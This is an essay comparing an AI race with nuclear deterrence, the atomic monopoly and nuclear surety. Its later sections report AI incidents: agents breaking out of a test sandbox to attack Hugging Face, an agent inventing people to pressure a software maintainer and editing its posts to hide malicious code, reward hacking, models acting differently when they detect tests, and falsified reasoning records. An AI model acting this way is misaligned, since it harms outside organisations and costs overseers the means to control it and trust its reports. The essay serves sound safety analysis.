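Defenders could also make themselves harder to predict by disconnecting their command systems from outside networks, or by flipping coins in a private room to choose their mode of attack. If missile defences became very good, defenders might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

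An attacker would need to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because even a few remaining weapons could do so much damage. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, discusses a strike that destroys 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. If China has about 600 warheads, such a strike would leave it with 30, enough to destroy many American cities.

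An AI-driven boom could make the United States far richer than China without making it safe to attack China. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win if it cares more.

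The best reply to Fearon is that a rival might not have time to adopt the countermeasures he lists. The post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that states have always managed to protect their deterrents, but attributes this to the slow pace of technology. If the United States had acquired a mature force of long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, it might have been tempted to strike before they could diversify. AI that automated military research could create a similar situation by putting one side years or decades ahead.

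Another reply is that people are poorly equipped to judge what a superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can deserve attention even if it is hard to conceive of. They compare humans speculating about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no estimate of how likely a disarming strike is, and the same uncertainty makes a planned victory as hard to predict as a defeat.

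AI could also help the defender. The Modern War Institute expects AI to speed up the old contest between those who hide nuclear weapons and those who look for them. Better sensors might detect submarines from tiny changes in water temperature, but swarms of underwater drones could imitate submarines and draw searchers away. Any decisive lead might be brief, and hard for either side to recognise while it lasted.

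Fearon's case is convincing against a lead of months, or even a few years, over a rival that keeps improving its own forces, but weaker against a sudden leap of several decades. The argument for racing to gain a decisive advantage therefore depends on expecting such a leap. The attempt could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, observes that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might attack first.

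### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States has already had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon. It was the only country with the atomic bomb for about 49 months, from the Trinity test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

The bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much. It also let the United States protect Western Europe cheaply after most of its soldiers had gone home. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from attacking there, but there is little evidence that he was considering it. American scientists gained several years of experience designing weapons, which they used to make bombs that needed less uranium and plutonium.

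The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not let Washington dictate events. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support. That June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but they carried no atomic bombs. The Western allies broke the blockade by supplying the city from the air. Mao Zedong's forces were close to winning the Chinese civil war when the monopoly ended.

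One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and fifty in 1948. A war would have hurt the Soviet Union terribly without stopping its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also emphasise ethical and political restraints. Americans had just fought a world war, and few wanted to start another to preserve a technical lead.

The American nuclear monopoly also didn't let Washington set the rules for nuclear weapons. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The main agreements on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons came in the 1960s, when both superpowers had large arsenals and something to trade. This is evidence against Anthropic's expectation that a big American lead offers the best prospects for agreement with China. A rival that is far behind may want to catch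 up before it accepts limits.

The monopoly ended because the Soviet Union had capable physicists, a crash programme and spies. American and British aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials refused to believe it had happened until they saw more evidence. The United States then hurried to build the hydrogen bomb and exploded its first full-scale device in 1952. The Soviets tested a comparable design three years later.

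A defender of racing could say that a lead in ASI might grow, because ASI could help build its own successors. The first atomic bombs did nothing to speed up the next ones, so the American lead could only shrink once the Soviets began to catch up. This is a real objection to the analogy, but it also means that the atomic monopoly doesn't support the hope of permanent dominance.

### A few months ahead

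American AI developers have a much shorter lead than the makers of the atomic bomb had. Anthropic cites estimates that put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and calls those estimates uncertain. Even the 12 to 24 month lead it hopes to secure would be less than half as long as the atomic monopoly. Chinese companies have also released many strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who rely on those models are at least as far behind as the Chinese companies, and further behind when the companies don't release their best models.

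This kind of lag is based on test scores. If a Chinese model reaches a score in September that an American model reached in March, the lag on that test is six months. The lag doesn't show how well either model works in a real army, how many copies each country can run, or whether anyone has built the drones the model would direct. A company may also do well on familiar tests by imitating a rival's answers, then do worse on unfamiliar problems.

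A country can run only as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very different numbers of AI workers, so a small lag on benchmarks understates the American advantage in this respect.

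But factories and armies change more slowly than software. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied the military effects of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which many industries can use. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think AI progress is rather unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. The country that invents a general-purpose technology may gain less than one that spreads it through its economy, trains people to use it, and reorganises work around it. For example, an army can't use a new drone swarm design until someone builds factories to make the drones and teaches soldiers to fight with them.

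China's plan to spread AI through its existing industries looks sensible on this view, and Anthropic concedes that wider adoption could outweigh an American lead in model quality. But Anthropic disagrees about speed, and expects a government to field new capabilities in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination within weeks. This is believable where the AI needs no new equipment, such as when an existing drone swarm receives new software. A country without drones would first have to acquire them.

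Cyber security provides the strongest argument that a short lead is valuable. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those flaws before anyone repaired them. A few months were enough to improve the defences of a widely used program, and the repairs remain after the lead is gone. But this kind of advantage falls far short of the ability to disarm a nuclear power.

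### Stealing the lead

A rival can shorten the lead by stealing the leader's model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. A spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet workers still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable chips and people who know how to run it.

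Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies could not keep a determined state from stealing their models. Level five on an influential five-level security scale means protection against the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and they could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. AI might help defenders find weaknesses, but it might also help thieves.

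Distillation is a less complete form of copying, because the copier sees only the model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also says smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers have helped Chinese developers stay close. If Anthropic is right, each American advance gives Chinese companies something new to copy, so racing ahead speeds them up too. Anthropic proposes protecting the lead better. Limits on chips would help even after a theft, because a stolen model is less useful to a country that can run few copies of it.

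Strict security has its own drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman write that intense surveillance of staff and isolated computer networks might drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating work in one place would make it easier to attack. They also see a dilemma for anyone seeking a decisive advantage, because rivals who can steal the technology can keep up, while those who cannot may decide that force is the only way to prevent their own defeat.

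### Whether our victory would be better

The case for democracies going first is strongest when the rival is a government that would use AI against its own people. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Better AI would make such repression cheaper and harder to escape, and exports would make the technology available to other governments.

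Chinese developers also appear to take fewer precautions. According to Anthropic, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. A US government centre tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures come from American sources and concern misuse more than loss of control, but they support the view that it matters whose standards prevail.

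Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia if the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also overpower American institutions. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Congress and the courts could restrain the AI's controllers only if those controllers chose to obey.

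The bomb posed much less of this danger. A president cannot use nuclear weapons to read citizens' messages, break up a demonstration or arrest a judge. In 1948 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and it still held a presidential election that Truman was widely expected to lose. AI that can do the work of analysts, police officers and soldiers would help a government rule its own country as well as threaten others.

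Amodei shares much of this worry. He notes that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful order, and thinks that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, perhaps through an off switch held by judges, and that governments ban the weapons' domestic use. He would also give people facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He recommends stronger outside checks on companies, and cites the independent trust that helps govern Anthropic.

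These safeguards would help, but writing them into law takes time, and Amodei complains that Congress moves far more slowly than AI. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would push governments to develop ASI quickly and in secret, when the public most needs to know what they are building. A country could therefore win the race before deciding who may give the system orders. In 2017, OpenAI's founders already feared that one of them could gain that control.

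If either country must have a decisive advantage, it is still better for the United States to have it. The United States has courts, elections and a free press that might restrain the owner of an ASI, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable checks. But this is no reason to create the advantage if both countries could do without it. Fearon makes a similar point about the most extreme forecasts. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, racing for such power would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

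## How nuclear weapons stay under their owners' control

Anyone who hopes to gain dominance, influence over the rules or time for safety work by building AGI first is relying on premise 4, the control premise. That premise has held for nuclear weapons for eighty years.

A warhead has no aims, and it can't copy or improve itself. If its owners neglect it, it gradually stops working because some of its materials decay. South Africa dismantled its six bombs without any resistance from the weapons themselves, though officials had to keep the dismantling secret and find other work for the engineers.

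People can also calculate and test the physics of a warhead. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Its laboratories still assess every year whether the weapons would work, using computer models, experiments and disassembled sample warheads. The old test results remain useful because a warhead's behavior doesn't change through learning.

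### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has no aims, but it can still endanger its owners if somebody steals it, drops it, or fires it without permission. The American term for preventing this is "surety". *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule".

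The two halves of the rule conflict, because every lock that makes an unauthorised explosion less likely could also delay an authorised one. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, later said that the Air Force had set the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch in a war, but the Air Force denies this.

The first safeguard is physical custody. Armed forces guard the weapons, and if an intruder gets hold of one, the guards must do whatever it takes to recover it immediately. The government checks that everyone who works near a weapon is reliable, both before they start and throughout their time in the job. The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

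Codes prevent people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without permission. In late 1960, American legislators touring NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. A thief or rebellious ally who seizes a locked weapon cannot arm it without the right code. The crews of American missiles, submarines and bombers also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons, and commanders send it only after the president gives the order. Under the Department of Defense policy directive *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), only the president can give that order.

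Planners also tried to ensure that a loss of communication would stop an attack. The European Leadership Network (2025) traces the term "fail-safe" to an Air Force plan for bombers that took off during an alert. The bombers would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction, so a crew whose radio failed would turn back.

Engineers protect against accidents in a similar way. They design a warhead so that a fire or crash severe enough to destroy its safety features will disable it first. To detonate, the warhead also needs a signal of intent, which a person must enter and the weapon can't store. According to the Department of Defense, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a serious accident. If 4,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance that any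 of them would ever explode prematurely in normal conditions would be about four in a million.

These figures could be wrong, because they come from calculations and tests of components rather than from observing a billion warheads over their lifetimes. But engineers can list the hazards they are protecting against, such as lightning, fire, bullets and plane crashes. They can also estimate how each would affect the weapon, and a hazard like lightning doesn't adapt to get around the safety features.

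### Goldsboro, Petrov and Minot

Control of nuclear weapons has never been perfect. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. One bomb came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that would have followed a deliberate drop. The other hit a muddy field so hard that recovery teams never dug all of it out. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

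On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new warning system. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

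The third case was a failure of custody. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the usual guards and then flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads were missing.

*A Beginner's Guide to Nuclear Weapons* (2025), by campaigners against the weapons, credits luck with preventing accidental nuclear war so far. That is fair, since the record of nuclear surety would be very different if Petrov had trusted the false warning or one switch at Goldsboro had failed.

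But these were failures of wiring, sensors and people, not cases of a weapon working against its owners. The bomb at Goldsboro began arming because its plane broke up in flight, and the warheads left Minot because crews loaded them by mistake. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if the country's leaders were dead, followed a plan that its designers had chosen, and by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker.

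This difference matters for prevention, though it would not have helped the people of Goldsboro if the bomb had exploded. A faulty switch stays faulty in the same way until someone replaces it, so engineers could learn from one accident and correct every weapon of that type. Donnell (2011) writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a Sandia paper, that weapon designers learned from past accidents, incidents and tests how robust their safety measures had to be.

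### The fear that the air would burn

The closest nuclear parallel to losing control of an AI is the fear that a single test might burn the whole atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a more powerful weapon based on fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Fusion needs enormous heat, which a fission bomb could supply. But nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and air is mostly nitrogen. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world, and the hydrogen in the oceans might burn as well.

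Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to a lake in Michigan, where Arthur Compton, the physicist who had hired him, was on holiday. In the film *Oppenheimer* he goes to Einstein instead, as Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* points out. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but 1942 seems more likely, because Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, remembered Oppenheimer already considering the danger that year.

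Bethe, who had explained how the sun burns hydrogen, told an interviewer that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was, in Bethe's words, "incredibly impossible". Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes that remark from a 1991 interview.

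Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, in a secret report known as LA-602. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. At any temperature *T*, their safety factor is

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss at } T}{\text{rate of energy gain at } T}$$

If *S* is above 1 at every temperature, the air always cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the fire goes out.

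Most of the energy is lost through electrons, which break free of their atoms in extremely hot air, take energy from the nuclei, and give it off as radiation. The radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The energy gained from fusion was harder to estimate, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists therefore assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. For instance, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough.

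Even on these assumptions, the air always lost more energy than it gained from fusion. The losses were thousands of times larger than the gains at lower temperatures, but this ratio, the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. It fell to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees, which the report calls the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

No bomb could have heated enough air to anywhere near that temperature. That would have required a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, or a cube ten metres on each side. Radiation escaping such a large fireball would also have taken extra energy from the electrons through Compton scattering.

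The report ends less confidently than it begins. It does not rule out some "less simple mode of burning", and it calls for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had admitted to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from what they knew.

Two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, returned to the problem in 1979 and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They also calculated that igniting the oceans would have taken twenty times as much heavy hydrogen in the water and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

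Before the Trinity test, the physicists had identified a specific way the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, calculated its effects and ruled it out. The remaining danger was that they had made a mistake. On the morning of the test, the flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. People sometimes tell this story as though the scientists had tested the bomb without knowing whether it would end the world. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, did so in a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", where he worried that rivalry with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks.

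AI developers have no equivalent calculation to check.

### The risk Compton would accept

Years after the meeting at the lake, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This is a direct answer to the racing argument. Compton believed that Germany might be building a bomb, and it is hard to imagine a worse rival, but he still preferred defeat to this risk because no one wins if everyone dies. Katzke and Futerman reason similarly about ASI, which could threaten the survival of the country that built it if its developers lost control.

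Accounts differ on how much risk Compton would have accepted. In her 1959 magazine article, Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued. When Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated her number in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

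Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions Buck's interview, because many of its quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The remark about slavery has better support than the number because it also appears in that memoir, though Compton published the memoir more than a decade after the meeting at the lake.

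Bethe had sounded less certain at first. TIME reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". The two statements can be reconciled, because ignition was impossible if the calculation was right, but in 1945 there was still some chance that the calculation was wrong.

A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths, far fewer than the war was causing every day. If Buck's number was real, the limit looks strict when one counts only those people, but less strict when one also counts everyone who would never be born.

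The physicists seem to have settled among themselves the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that they told any civilian leader about the possibility before the test. Hitler did hear about it, and Albert Speer recalled in his memoirs that Hitler was unhappy at the thought of ruling a "glowing star".

In 1946 the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar fear about an underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. No one can reduce every imaginable risk to zero, but Bridgman was right that a few specialists were asking everyone else to rely on their calculations.

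### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American weapon designers exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. They had badly miscalculated its power. Clark (2001), in a mailing-list post, retells the story from the memoir of Bernard O'Keefe, who attended most of the American tests. The designers had hoped for five megatons at best, the force of five million tons of TNT, and got over fifteen. Experienced observers fifty miles away briefly wondered whether the atmosphere had caught fire after all.

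The designers had assumed that part of the fuel would stay inert, but it burned too. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands in the Marshalls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's crew died that September. The next test in the series, later the same month, was also more powerful than predicted.

Castle Bravo shows that experts building a well-studied device can be wrong about its yield by a factor of three. That is reason for more caution about the first calculation, even though it turned out to be right. But the designers' mistake caused a single explosion, which ended when the fuel ran out. The fallout did lasting harm, but it became less radioactive with time. Nothing at Bikini was trying to spread, hide, or stop the Americans from cancelling the next test, so they could measure the error and correct their theory.

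### Surety for AI models

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, developers should treat them with the same level of surety as nuclear weapons. She doubts this is possible. Governments guard warheads with fences and soldiers, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as possible.

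Gibbons gives companies some credit for holding back. Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted organisations so they could repair weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI recently delayed its most advanced model. But in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board, organised themselves into teams, and broke out of their test environment to attack another company, Hugging Face, to get information. The designers had believed that the task was impossible. She uses the incident to illustrate why surety is easier for warheads.

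She is describing two different problems. The first is custody, or keeping a model away from criminals, and there are plenty of lessons from nuclear history about guards, vetting and codes. The second is keeping a model from leaving its test environment by itself, and no nuclear guard has ever had to stop a weapon from leaving on its own.

Nuclear surety also started badly. The bombs at Goldsboro lacked many later safety features, and the first electronic locks arrived seventeen years after Hiroshima. AI surety might improve in the same way, but nuclear engineers had decades to improve the safeguards on a device that changed slowly and never responded to them. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the July agents found a weakness in the barrier around them and used it.

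Gibbons also compares who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, from anywhere on earth. At AI companies, a few individuals decide whether to release models that could eventually help other people do enormous harm. According to a New Yorker profile that War on the Rocks cites, one of Sam Altman's former colleagues told another that Altman was not the person who should have "his finger on the button".

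The president is subject to checks that AI executives are not. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can begin removing him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an order that violates the laws of war. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to agree to a nuclear first strike. AI executives are not elected and answer to investors. Employees who disagree can resign publicly, and some have, but the executives still decide what to release.

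These checks on the president are weaker than the list suggests. Gibbons concedes there are real questions about how they work in practice. Impeachment takes weeks, but a missile can reach its target in about half an hour, so in an emergency the only check likely to matter is an officer's refusal. Elected officials also don't always push companies towards caution. When Anthropic refused to drop its objections to the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance, it lost its Defense Department contract, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk". Courts have since found the designation unlawful.

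Still, her comparison is a strong argument for outside control over AI releases. The usual defence of giving a president sole authority is that there may be only minutes to respond to an attack. No company has to decide within minutes whether to release a model, so someone else has time to examine it first.

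## Why an AI system may not stay under its builders' control

Engineers choose every part of a warhead for a purpose. AI developers write the program that trains a model, but not the behaviour that training produces, which they often discover only by running the model.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

A modern AI model is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights a little at a time to improve a score. Developers can see every weight and still not know what the model has learned. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that we understand such a network little better than we could read thoughts by looking inside a brain.

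Developers train their most capable models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader often checks only the result. If the model cheats and the grader misses it, training strengthens the cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking. About a decade ago, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

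Current models do this on much harder tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run, it found that models had probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. Developers often want a model to find clever shortcuts, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from forbidden ones during training.

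A wrong goal can stay hidden because it usually leads to the right behaviour. Suppose one model has learned the goal of solving problems and another has learned the goal of getting high scores. They will act alike when honest work is the easiest way to score. The difference appears only when cheating is easier or the problem has no honest solution.

None of this requires a model to want anything. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and the word does suggest a rebellion that nobody has observed. A "goal" here is only a pattern in what a system does, as a heat-seeking missile has the goal of reaching an engine. But engineers chose the missile's goal, whereas AI developers have to infer a model's goal from its behaviour.

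Correcting one fault can also create another. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### Systems that act by themselves

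Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent is a model that works through a long task by running programs, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Companies pay for agents because nobody has to approve each step, and an agent that keeps trying after the obvious approach fails is worth more than one that gives up. But the same persistence can lead an agent to do things its builders never intended.

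The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could break into software. OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, inside sandboxes (computers sealed off from the internet). Of these exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, some because they were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved exercises began looking for other ways to pass.

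Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

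The agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

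Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then continued. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, but dropped the objection when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

These findings have limits. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says the report notes every important removal. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

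The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case that involved more deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

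In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so this was not an escape.

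Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI had misconfigured some runs so that the challenge seemed to have no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. Anthropic later reviewed the episode and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model persisted even when Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers.

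### Telling a test from the real thing

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can pick up signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for covert actions, such as lying about completed work or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 test environments. They then trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such behaviour before it acted. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%.

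The researchers could not rule out that some of this improvement came from the model recognising tests. Its written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, so they altered the reasoning to make the model treat the same situation either as a test or as real. It took more covert actions when it treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test.

Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and took real companies for part of a test. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

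The three models involved each responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking. It caused the most serious harm by reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. A newer, unreleased model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

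Developers can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a test. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test, or do damage in the real world because it thinks it is still being tested. AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Developers try to get around this by reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. In more than 7% of the July transcripts, investigators found that an agent had falsified the record of what it was doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that these were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a more worrying claim from unnamed sources that some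 unreleased models show signs of concealing their reasoning. Outsiders can't yet check that claim, but if it is right, developers are losing one of their best ways of finding hidden faults.

### Why there is no ignition report for AI

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere because they knew which reaction to fear and could assume the worst about anything they hadn't measured. AI researchers have no equation for predicting from a model's parameters how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried. They can't assume the worst either, because they don't know the full range of things a very capable model might do.

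Instead, developers can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four arguments a developer might make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might try, but safeguards would stop it.
- It could cause a catastrophe, but can be trusted not to.
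- AI advisers that have earned trust judge it to be safe.

The simplest argument that an AI system is safe is that it isn't capable of causing serious harm, but this argument gets weaker with every improvement in the model. Builders could argue instead that the system can be trusted, but that depends on tests the model might recognise as tests. If they rely on AI advisers to judge whether the system is safe, they have to show that the advisers can be trusted too.

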